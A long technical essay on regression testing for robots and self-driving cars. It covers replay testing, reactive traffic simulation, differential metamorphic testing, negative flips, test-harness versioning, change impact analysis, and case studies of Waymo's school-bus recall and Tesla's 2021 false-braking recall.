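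In open loop, the replay program feeds the recorded sensor data to the new version one moment at a time and stores the outputs, which don't affect later inputs. If the new version commands a sharp left turn, the next camera image still comes from a car that drove straight on. Both versions therefore receive exactly the same inputs.

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, has a regression test of this kind, which its documentation describes under the title *Process replay*. The test has one recorded stretch of driving for each make of car. It plays the recording through individual programs, including the planner, the controller and the program that estimates the car's location, and compares their outputs with stored outputs from a run known to be good. When the outputs differ, the developers check whether they meant to change anything. If they did, they replace the stored outputs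 with the new ones. They can also tell the test to ignore particular messages or fields.

ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* describes a stricter comparison for drone software. It covers only the state estimator, which combines sensor readings into an estimate of the drone's motion. Developers use it when they have removed dead code or renamed functions and expect no effect. A script flies a simulated drone with the main version of the software, runs the new code on the log from that flight, and checks that the estimates are the same. In the documented example, it compared 66,495 messages and found no errors. The method suits these changes well because the estimates should stay the same and the recording fixes the inputs.

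Open-loop testing can't show what the robot's actions would have led to. Suppose a new planner drifts towards the kerb by five centimetres a second. On a real road the car would reach the kerb in under half a minute, but in an open-loop test the car is reset to its recorded position in the middle of the lane at every step, so the planner never seems to be off by more than a few centimetres.

### Closed loop, and a collision that would not have happened

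In closed loop, the new version's commands move a simulated robot. The simulator calculates the robot's new position, generates what its sensors would detect from there, and passes that to the software for the next step. The other road users may still follow the recording, though. A car that was beside the junction at second 7 of the real drive will be there at second 7 of the simulation, whatever the robot has done. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces a driving benchmark called nuPlan, warns that such a simulation diverges quickly once the planner acts differently from the recording.

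Suppose a robot car is driving at 10 metres per second, with another car 10 metres behind at the same speed. In the recording, the old version kept going. The new version brakes at 3 m/s², perhaps because it has noticed a child near the road. The follower keeps to its recorded positions, so after *t* seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 3 × *t*² metres. The gap reaches zero when 1.5 × *t*² = 10, after about 2.6 seconds. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the following driver reacted after one second and braked at 4 m/s².

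| Time since braking began | Speed of the robot car | Gap, recorded follower | Gap, follower who reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 7 m/s | 8.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 2 s | 4 m/s | 4 m | 6 m |
| 2.6 s | 2.2 m/s | 0 m | 5 m |

The driver who reacts stops with about four metres to spare, but the recorded car does not react and hits the robot at a relative speed of nearly 28 km/h. In the test results, this is recorded as a collision caused by the update.

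This can happen even if the new version never brakes. If it drives just 1 m/s slower than the old one, the follower reaches it after ten seconds. *SimNet* (2021) describes such false rear-end collisions, in which the car was driving slightly slower than in the recording. Accelerating can also cause a false collision. In an example from *TrajGen* (2022), a car cuts in front of a self-driving car. The old version gave way, but the upgraded version accelerates, as it has the right to do, and the replayed car steers into it.

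Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They reconstructed scenes from real driving logs, had four driving systems drive through them, and ran 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacts. They counted a collision as the driving system's fault unless its car was standing still or a faster vehicle had hit it from behind. With replayed traffic, 195 episodes contained a collision that was not the system's fault, compared with nine when the traffic could react. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent followed braking harder than 4 m/s². Collisions that were the system's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance.

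Replay can also hide faults. In the *SimNet* experiments, a learned planner would not set off at a junction until the cars around it moved. Replayed cars always moved off, as they had in the recording, so the planner did too. The fault appeared only when the other cars were also waiting for the planner.

### Limiting the divergence

One remedy is to simulate traffic that reacts. In nuPlan, vehicles can start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow a car-following rule, so they slow down when the gap ahead shrinks. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian who waited for the old version to pass will also wait when the new version stops to let her cross.

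Test results then depend on the traffic model. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half of all episodes switched between collision and no collision, and one driving system's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement also changed the number of vehicles, so the effect of behaviour alone may be smaller. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their own reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

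A more realistic-looking traffic model is not necessarily a safer choice. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested learned traffic models on situations in which the self-driving car departs from the recording. All of them had far fewer collisions than replaying the recorded traffic, but one model had fewer collisions and risky encounters than another that reproduced recorded driving more accurately.

Simulated drivers can also react better than real ones, which can hide a regression. If an update makes the car brake hard for no reason, an attentive simulated driver behind it stops in time, so the test passes, but a tired driver on a real road might not stop in time. A team that uses reactive traffic should therefore count needless braking as well as crashes.

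Another remedy is to replay only short stretches. In the braking example, the robot is 40 centimetres from its recorded position after half a second, 1.5 metres after one second and 6 metres after two. If the tester puts it back on the recorded path every second, the recorded traffic remains roughly plausible. But the test then covers only what happens within a second. Overtaking a van takes longer than that, and the planner that drifts towards the kerb never drifts far because each reset returns the robot to the middle of the lane.

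The tester could also stop the simulation when the car strays too far from the recorded path. Li and colleagues set a similar limit for sensor data. Their simulated camera images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path, so they measured how far it could stray before a driving system's own object detection suffered. The limit was three metres sideways for one system and two for another, and they also limited the difference in heading to ten degrees. Under this rule, 78 per cent of the simulated steps were trustworthy. The rule covers only the images, and a driver behind might have reacted well before the car reached these limits.

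The third option is to stay in open loop and compare the outputs of single modules, as openpilot and ArduPilot do. This is fast and avoids simulated traffic, but it doesn't show whether a difference matters. A planned path 20 centimetres further to the left might be better, worse or neither. The planner also receives the old perception module's output from the log, so the test won't show whether the new planner and the new perception module work badly together. The log must also contain everything the new code needs. For ArduPilot, the log must have the same structure as the version under test, and the drone must have recorded it with a special setting switched on.

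These methods work better together than alone. Open-loop replay takes little enough compute to run on thousands of hours of driving, and it shows where the two versions' outputs differ. The team can then simulate only those moments in closed loop, with reactive traffic.

### Searching for situations where the versions differ

Recorded drives consist mostly of uneventful moments that both versions handle well. The tool CoCoMagic searches for situations in which they behave differently. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues tested it on InterFuser, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data, by comparing the original model with one they had retrained on additional data (*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, 2025). Some of CoCoMagic's alarms turned out to be simulator noise.

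The old version does not serve as the oracle here. CoCoMagic uses metamorphic relations, such as "if it starts to rain, the car should slow down". Each test consists of a driving scenario and a change to it, for example clear weather turning to rain. The tool simulates the scenario with and without the change for both versions, and measures by how much each version breaks the relation. Its score for the test is

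| max(*E*new, 0) − max(*E*old, 0) |

where *E* is the size of the violation and negative values, which mean the version kept the relation, count as zero. A test therefore scores highly only if one version breaks the relation much more than the other.

The search keeps a population of five scenarios and another of five changes. It combines scenarios with changes and scores each scenario and each change by its best combination. It then creates the next generation from high-scoring members by exchanging and altering features such as the weather or the positions of pedestrians. An archive of good and varied members keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of situation. The search also penalizes tests that differ too much from a set of about 800 situations from earlier simulated drives.

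In one of the tests it found, the car drives through a junction in clear weather. The change adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The original version slowed down and stopped well short of the pedestrian. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close by her, a violation of 1.14 compared with none for the original.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared CoCoMagic with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and change together as one unit, and with random search. Each method had 500 simulated evaluations and ten attempts.

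| Method | Average score of the tests found | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | 1.55 | 7.4 hours |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.01 | 9.0 hours |
| Random search | 1.11 | 8.9 hours |

CoCoMagic also found distinct tests sooner. Its area under the curve of tests found against simulations used was 126 per cent larger than the genetic algorithm's and 169 per cent larger than random search's. The genetic algorithm did better when the researchers accepted milder differences but counted only tests that were very unlike each other. Nobody knew beforehand which regressions the retraining had caused, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of them CoCoMagic missed. The experiment also covered only one update to one driving system.

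Because the score is an absolute difference, the search finds improvements as well as regressions. The researchers therefore used the results to extract short rules that describe when the versions differ and which is better. The retrained version tended to do worse when pedestrians ahead were very close and all moving, and better when the car was driving slowly in the dark. Four engineers from industry rated ten such rules 3.8 out of 5 on average for deciding what to test next.

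"Better" and "worse" here refer only to the metamorphic relation, so they can mislead. Suppose the old version drives at 50 km/h in dry weather and 40 in rain, and a more cautious new version drives at 35 in both. The new version breaks the rule about slowing down in the rain, even though it is slower than the old one in both conditions. Yousefizadeh and colleagues say that a person has to decide whether a difference should block a release.

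Keeping the tests realistic also has drawbacks. When the search started from the recorded situations and was penalized for departing from them, its tests were 47 per cent closer to those situations than with neither measure. But it found about a third fewer distinct tests, and their average score was 35 per cent lower.

### Negative flips

Comparing two versions over many scenarios usually produces two pass rates, and a higher pass rate can hide a lot of regressions. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 920. The update may have fixed 20 scenarios and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 40. If the 60 are parking manoeuvres and the 40 are encounters with pedestrians, most people would prefer the old version.

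A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 40 of 1,000, or 4 per cent. This rate can never exceed the new version's error rate, which makes it hard to compare versions with different error rates. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. If the error rate is 8 per cent, the result is 0.5, so the team could have avoided half of the new version's failures by not updating.

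*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that, in extreme cases, negative flips affect even images that the old model classified with high confidence. A team therefore can't concentrate only on borderline cases. The paper's training method reduced negative flips on two standard sets of images without lowering overall accuracy.

These studies deal with images and text, where each input has one known answer and a model normally gives the same output every time. A robot's test verdicts can flip even when its software hasn't changed. When Li and colleagues reran identical tests, 5 to 6 per cent of the collision outcomes changed. In a suite of 1,000 scenarios that would be 50 to 60 flips, about half of them negative, so most of the 40 negative flips in the example could be due to chance. The team can estimate this share by running the old version twice and counting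 the flips between the two runs.

### When the test changes instead of the software

Results can also change when engineers edit the test harness (the code that feeds tests to a system and scores its answers) but leave the software under test unchanged. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be for learned world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. Developers use these models in software for driving and for planning robots' movements.

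Huo and colleagues used a benchmark called IntPhys 2, which has 506 tests. Each test is a pair of videos, one showing something physically possible, such as a barrier stopping a solid object, and the other something impossible, such as the object passing through it. The model passes if its scores rank the possible video as more plausible. The researchers ran every test under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used as context. They labelled each test by how many of the four verdicts were correct, a protocol they call TetraState. They then compared three versions of the harness for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, without changing the model.

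| Change to the harness | Accuracy | Tests whose label changed | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a scoring bug | 48.3% → 48.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Different way of scoring the context | 48.5% → 51.1% | 214 | 114 | 100 |

The bug was that the code averaging the model's prediction errors into one score also counted filler entries, which were all zeros. The harness never crashed and its scores looked normal, so the team found the fault only by reading the code. After the repair, the results of 11 tests changed. Eight of them went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

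The second change, which was deliberate, raised accuracy by 2.6 points even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Huo and colleagues calculate accuracy only over tests with a clear majority among the four verdicts, and the number of tests without one rose from 36 to 64. Accuracy therefore went from 228 out of 470 to 226 out of 442.

Counting negative flips would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, because the majority verdict on them stayed the same. In 35 of these, the model went from being right under all four settings to being right under three.

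The experiment probably overstates how much a typical harness change matters. V-JEPA 2 was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and a model that barely prefers one video to the other may switch its choice after any change in scoring. A better model might switch less often. Huo and colleagues also developed their comparison method after seeing these two changes, and tried it on one model and one benchmark. Still, a pass mark based on accuracy alone would have accepted both changes without anyone checking the individual tests.

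### Version control for the whole test

The model had not changed, so it did not cause any of the 114 tests to get worse. If a team had updated the model and the harness in the same week, it could not have told which change made the tests worse. To find out, it would have to run the old model with the new harness, which is possible only if it has kept both versions of each.

Huo and colleagues argue that the test harness is part of the system under test, so every version of it should be kept, as software teams already do with their code. Each of their results carries an identifier that covers the model, the video preparation, the scoring code and the settings. The program that adds up the results will not combine those with different identifiers. A separate file lists hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents, so that any later change can be detected.

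Testers must keep more things unchanged for a robot than for ordinary software. These include the simulator and its settings, the maps, the random seeds, the traffic model, the thresholds in the rules and the recordings. The appearance of other cars also matters. *RECAST* (2026) reports that one driving system had different outcomes in the same scenes depending on how the simulator drew the vehicle in front of it.

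Recordings are harder to keep than code because, as Jiang and colleagues warned, they are bulky and go out of date. If a team fits a new camera, images from the old one no longer show what the new software will receive. According to openpilot's documentation, teams that maintain their own variant of the software and their own reference outputs should store the outputs with an extension of the version-control program Git that handles large files, and update a small file that records the current version of the code.

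Reference outputs can drift even under perfect version control, because when developers accept a difference, the new output becomes the standard for the next comparison. Suppose a team allows each update to reduce the robot's distance from cyclists by up to 15 centimetres, and five updates in a row each reduce it by 10. Every comparison passes, but the distance falls from 1.0 metre to 0.5. One of the Google engineers complained that their results were too noisy to reveal such a slow decline, but even a perfectly repeatable test would accept all five updates. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as the previous one would reveal the total reduction.

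## How a small change alters behaviour elsewhere

Comparing two versions shows how they differ only in the situations that a team has tried. The team could choose those situations better if it knew beforehand which parts and behaviours of the system an update can affect. Working this out is called change impact analysis. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) follows the software researchers Arnold and Bohner in distinguishing two approaches. Dependency analysis follows links within the software, such as one function calling another. Traceability analysis follows links between documents, such as those from a requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it.

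A change is local if its effects stay within a small, predictable part of the system around the edited code. Engineers divide software into modules largely to keep changes local. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes well-designed modules as parts that engineers can modify without affecting how other modules behave.

### What a dependency graph can rule out

An online shop's program might have five functions. `price` adds up the items in the basket, `tax` calculates the tax on that price, `delivery` works out the postage from the weight, `total` adds the three amounts, and `label` prints the customer's address. If a programmer edits `tax`, the total may change, because `total` uses the result. The postage and the label can't change, because `delivery` and `label` don't use the tax or anything calculated from it.

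A dependency graph records such relations as arrows, each running from a function to the functions that use its result. An edit can affect only the functions reachable from the edited function by following the arrows. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016) describes a more detailed analysis that tracks individual variables. It starts from the statements that may have changed. A function's output may change if it depends on a variable that one of these statements sets, or on the output of another function whose output may have changed.

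The resulting list is an upper bound, so it may include functions that the change does not affect but should not miss any that it does. The analysis depends on where the code changed, not on what the edit does, so if the programmer rewrites `tax` more neatly without changing its answers, `total` still goes on the list. The list can be too short if functions influence each other through links the tool cannot detect, such as the external library call that the Python test selection tool missed.

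The same reasoning works for a robot, with nodes in place of functions and topics in place of variables. An edit to a car's prediction module may affect planning and control, which use the predictions, but not localization. This bound is correct but much less useful than the one for the shop, because nearly everything a driving car does depends on its predictions. Robot modules can also affect each other in ways that a graph of messages leaves out.

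### Same format, different meaning

A perception module might report the distance to the vehicle ahead, measured from the car's front bumper. If an engineer changes it to measure from the lidar on the roof, 1.8 metres further back, every reported distance grows by 1.8 metres. An unchanged planner that is meant to stop 1.5 metres behind a parked van would then aim for a point 30 centimetres inside the van.

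The message still contains one number, in metres, in the same field, so the code compiles and every check on the message format passes. The dependency graph shows that the planner uses this number, but it shows this for every edit to the perception module, whether or not the edit is harmful.

Less obvious shifts can happen when one component relies on a number with no exact meaning, such as the confidence between 0 and 1 that object detectors usually attach to each object. An old detector might give pedestrians at dusk a confidence of about 0.6, while a new one, which finds more pedestrians overall, gives them 0.45. If the planner ignores everything below 0.5, the car stops reacting to pedestrians at dusk, even though the new detector still reports them and scores better on its own tests.

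### Timing and settings

Modules that exchange no data can still affect each other if they share a processor. Suppose a mapping module and a planner run on the same core, and both have to finish within each 100-millisecond cycle. Mapping takes 40 milliseconds and planning takes 50, which leaves 10 to spare. An update that slows mapping by 5 milliseconds does not affect the planner, but one that slows it by 15 brings the total to 105, so the work falls 5 milliseconds further behind in every cycle. After 20 cycles, or two seconds, the planner is a whole cycle late. In the earlier example of the parked van, a delay of 10 milliseconds determined whether the car waited or pulled out.

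Researchers can produce such delays on purpose. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) inserts an extra node that receives messages meant for another node and passes them on later. This doesn't require editing the original nodes, because ROS lets engineers rename topics through configuration. The researchers delayed navigation topics because they expected this to affect the robot's behaviour, and did not delay topics used only to display log messages.

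Settings are another hidden connection between nodes. A ROS parameter is a value, such as a speed limit, that nodes can look up. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) notes that parameters let nodes share data without sending each other messages. If an engineer wants the restaurant robot to stay further from the chairs, the easiest way may be to raise the parameter for the robot's radius from 25 to 35 centimetres. But the planner uses the same radius to decide which gaps the robot fits through, so it now requires a gap of 70 centimetres. If the kitchen door is 65 centimetres wide, the planner will no longer send the robot through it to fetch plates.

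No code changed in this example, so a tool that compares two versions of the code finds no difference. In ROS 2, each parameter belongs to one node, which makes the connection easier to trace, but teams often load the same value into several nodes from one file.

### Retrained models

Retraining can change every output of a neural network, because most of its weights contribute to every output. If an engineer adds 5,000 pictures of cyclists at night to the training data, nobody can be sure that only the detection of cyclists at night will change. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this principle "changing anything changes everything" and applies it to a model's inputs and training settings as well as its data. Many outputs may barely change, but nobody can tell from the code which ones will, so the team has to run the old and new models and compare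 them.

Retraining one model can also make other models worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an explicit specification. A programmer can look up what `tax` must return, but nobody has written down everything a planner relies on in a pedestrian detector's output.

Wu and colleagues call an update to a model a self-defeating improvement if the model scores better on its own test but a second model that uses its output scores worse, even after retraining on the new output. They say that improving one model often helps the models that depend on it, but they describe several ways it can harm them.

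Improving one model can harm another that relies on it, because the two may need different information. For example, a network might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, but that would ruin a second model that uses the network's output to tell dog breeds apart.

The second model may also be too simple to use the improvement. In a constructed example, an upstream model assigns each case a point on a plane, and a second model separates two classes of points with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so the straight line makes more mistakes than before. In another example, the second model can draw the right kind of curve, but six training points are too few to find the correct one.

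Finally, the errors of two upstream models may cancel out. Suppose a camera model places vehicles one metre too far away, a lidar model places them one metre too close, and the planner uses the average, which is correct. If engineers fix the camera model, the average places vehicles half a metre too close. Retraining the component that combines the two estimates would fix this simple case, but Wu and colleagues construct another case with opposite errors in which retraining does not help. They also report that improving one model can make the whole system worse in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

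*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a system that captions photographs using three models. In one photograph, the object detector wrongly found a computer. When the researchers removed that detection and set the confidence of every object that was really there to 1, the caption got worse and mentioned an object that the detector had not reported. Baidu's driving system Apollo combined 18 learned models, according to the same paper.

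### Effects that come back through the road

A robot's software turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the robot's movement then changes what its sensors read.

A new planner might keep the car 30 centimetres further to the right to leave more room for oncoming traffic. On one street, this brings the car so close to a tall hedge that the hedge hides the buildings its lidar uses as landmarks. The car's estimate of its own position then gets worse, even though nobody edited the localization module and it takes no input from the planner. An update can also change how other drivers behave. If an update makes the car hesitate longer at junctions, drivers behind it may overtake more often, which exposes the prediction module to situations that used to be rare.

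A robot's driving affects what its sensors record next, so a change to any module can affect every other module. The upper bound on the effects of a change is therefore the entire system, which is correct but doesn't help a tester. Within one planning cycle, or on a fixed recording, a change can affect only the modules downstream of it. For example, an edit to the planner can't change the localization module's output on sensor data that has already been recorded. This narrower bound becomes less useful the longer the robot drives on its own decisions.

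### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall report it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

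Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

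Waymo's report does not describe how the new method's predictions differed from the old one's. The new method may have predicted more often that a stopped bus would soon move off, which would make a car waiting nearby look like an obstacle. Such a prediction could be more accurate than the old one and still lead to the wrong decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
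| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm. Waymo finds the case through field monitoring, and the police issue no citation |
| 25 September | First citation that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in the rate at which cars pass school buses, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule |
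| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last citation that Waymo links to the fault |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The hotfix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way for other vehicles. It also improved their behaviour around school buses in other ways.

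NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about an event in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. This was the same day as the first case in Waymo's chronology, but neither document identifies the two as the same event.

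This clearly fits the definition of a regression, because Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The change was in prediction, but the features that made the car drive on were in software that Waymo had not changed. A dependency graph would probably have included those features, since they used the predictions. But it would also have included everything else that uses predictions, from merging onto motorways to letting pedestrians cross, and would not have singled out school buses.

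The fault was also rare per mile. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. Twelve citations in that distance is one per 1.3 million miles, though the police will not have seen every case. A large random sample of ordinary driving could easily have missed the fault. A test with a stopped school bus might have found it quickly, but the car would have passed if the test had ended when it stopped, before it started moving again.

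### After the school bus fix

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software update. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) referred to 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall. This count is wider than Waymo's 12 citations. In one of the 19 incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district also told NHTSA of five incidents in November that followed Waymo's software changes. At the time, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. STN Online's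 *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's count at 24 by the middle of January 2026.

At least one later incident happened differently from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

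On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's recall fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved this behaviour and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this reply but could not check it, and adds that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

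The cause of the later incidents is not established. It may be a gap in the fix, a separate fault, wrong answers from remote assistants, or a mixture of these.

The timing of the incidents also doesn't show that the fix had no effect. Vehicles drove with the fault for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, whereas the period afterwards ran for up to a year, including perhaps 36 weeks of school. Even if the fix had cut weekly incidents to a quarter, the later period would contain slightly more of them, 9 (36 × ¼) for every 8 before. A growing fleet would raise the later share further. Because incidents continued after the update, it did not end the problem, but measuring how much it helped would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after.

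### Tesla and a chip in sleep mode

A regression can also spread through hardware and timing, as one did at Tesla in October 2021. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) to NHTSA, the company sent firmware version 2021.36.5.2 on 23 October to cars in a limited early-access group for its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software. The cars had two computer chips, one of which went into a low-power sleep state in certain parking modes. When a car woke from such a mode, the new firmware could break communication between the chips. The neural networks that processed video on one chip then ran less regularly than they should have and sometimes reported negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger unnecessary collision warnings and emergency braking.

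Tesla does not explain how irregular running led to negative velocities, but a timing error could produce them. A car driving at 20 metres per second follows another at 10, so the gap shrinks by one metre every 100 milliseconds. If the software treats two images taken 100 milliseconds apart as only 33 milliseconds apart, it calculates that the gap is closing at 30 metres per second. Subtracting this from the car's own speed gives the vehicle ahead a velocity of −10 metres per second, as if it were reversing towards the car.

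Customers began to report false braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it, and on the others it switched off the two features or restored an earlier version. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault and had found the cause, and on Monday morning Tesla began sending out a corrected version. It received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

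Tesla started to distribute its fix within two days of the release, while Waymo took about seven weeks from its mid-September deployment, probably in part because the Tesla fault was easy to notice. A driver whose car brakes hard on an empty road notices at once and can complain. Waymo's cars had no driver, and a car that stops for a school bus and then passes it looks, in most of its data, like any car that stops and sets off again. Tesla's engineers could also repeat a known trigger, waking the car from a parking mode, until the fault appeared. Waymo's fault depended on the relative positions of the car, a particular bus and other traffic.

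A graph of which modules send messages to which would not have helped Tesla much. It would have shown that the vision networks feed the braking system, but not that the networks ran more or less regularly depending on how recently the car had woken from sleep. Replaying logs on a desktop computer would not have revealed the fault either, unless someone also simulated the chip waking up.

### How often effects are non-local

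Both recalls happened because something went wrong, so they show that a change can affect behaviour elsewhere but not how often this happens. Jiang and colleagues argue that small edits cascade, but they did not measure how often either.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,331 bug fixes, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware. The researchers found them by searching 15,099 accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "error". The root causes include misuse of another component's interface, mismanaged threads, faulty configuration, and problems with the versions of other software. One part of a system can disrupt another in any of these ways. The researchers also found that one bug may have several symptoms.

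Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, so that fixes covering several bugs wouldn't muddle the analysis. This excludes fixes that required developers to edit two modules together, so the collection can't show how often that happens. Even a complete collection would show where developers repaired a bug, not how far its effects had spread. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, could in principle have been fixed by changing a few lines in one file.

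Researchers also can't use a bug collection to find out how often changes have distant effects, because it leaves out the changes that caused no trouble. They could instead take, say, 200 past updates to a driving system, run each module before and after each update on the same recorded drives, and count how often the output of an unedited module changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version. This would still miss effects that arise when the car's changed driving alters what it senses next, which need a closed-loop simulation. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that small changes to robots usually spread is plausible but untested. Most edits, such as a corrected log message or a renamed variable, may well affect nothing else.

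### Contracts between modules

One way to address these problems is to write interface contracts between modules. A contract specifies the format of a message, what each number means, its permitted range, how old it may be, and how often a new one must arrive. A program can check much of this while the robot is running. If the contract specifies that distances are measured from the front bumper, a test can place an object at a known distance and compare that with the reported value. A rule that new velocity estimates must arrive at regular intervals could have let Tesla's braking system detect that the estimates were unreliable. The system would then have needed something else to rely on, because ignoring the estimates also means ignoring real emergencies.

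Contracts work less well for learned models, which have no full specification to base a contract on. A team can still set statistical requirements, for example that the detector must give a confidence above 0.5 to at least 99 per cent of pedestrians within 30 metres. This would catch the detector that gives pedestrians at dusk a confidence of 0.45, if the test data include enough pedestrians at dusk.

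A contract would probably not have prevented Waymo's regression, because the new prediction method may have met any reasonable requirement for predictions. To rule out the fault, somebody would have had to foresee that the software might class a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way. They could then simply have added a rule that the car must stay put.

### Maps of ROS software

Another approach is to build a better graph. HAROS, the tool that generates tests from written rules, starts from a model of a ROS system's structure. According to *The High-Assurance ROS Framework* (2021), the model covers the source files, start-up scripts, running nodes, their topics and services, and the store of shared parameters. An engineer who wants to change the restaurant robot's radius can use such a model to look up which nodes read it.

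The connections can also change while the robot works. *Automatic Extraction of Time-windowed ROS Computation Graphs from ROS Bag Files* (2023) gives the example of warehouse robots, whose nodes appear and disappear as the robots switch tasks. Its method divides the recorded messages of a run into time windows and draws a graph for each. It missed potentially relevant nodes in 49 recordings, and the researchers suggest getting these from the source code or the start-up scripts. A careful team would combine recordings with source code, because recordings leave out connections that the robot didn't use during the run, and source code includes some that may never be active.

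Neither kind of graph shows what a node is for, which matters when two sensible functions conflict, as keeping out of the way and waiting for a school bus did. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) infers the function of a ROS package from its name, description file and documentation, as a step towards a graph of how functions interact. This requires accurate documentation, and a package called "navigation" may contain dozens of behaviours that can conflict with each other. Engineers could also add an arrow between any two nodes that share a processor, which would show the mapping module's effect on the planner, but the road is harder to add because it connects all the nodes.

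### Modules or one network

A single network that turns sensor data into driving commands has no internal interfaces for a change to disrupt. Training adjusts all of it towards the same goal, so one part is less likely to get better at its own task while the driving gets worse. Wu and colleagues describe such self-defeating improvements in systems whose models are trained separately. They also explain why developers often can't train everything together. Some parts come from outside suppliers, some need retraining much more often than others, and some are not neural networks, so the training signal can't pass through them.

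When a single network controls the car, every update can affect every behaviour. To make the car wait properly at school buses, a team would retrain the same weights that handle cyclists and roundabouts, and would then have to check those behaviours again. Waymo could instead change the priority between two aims. Its modular design did not prevent the regression, but it let the engineers find the cause and repair it in a specific place.

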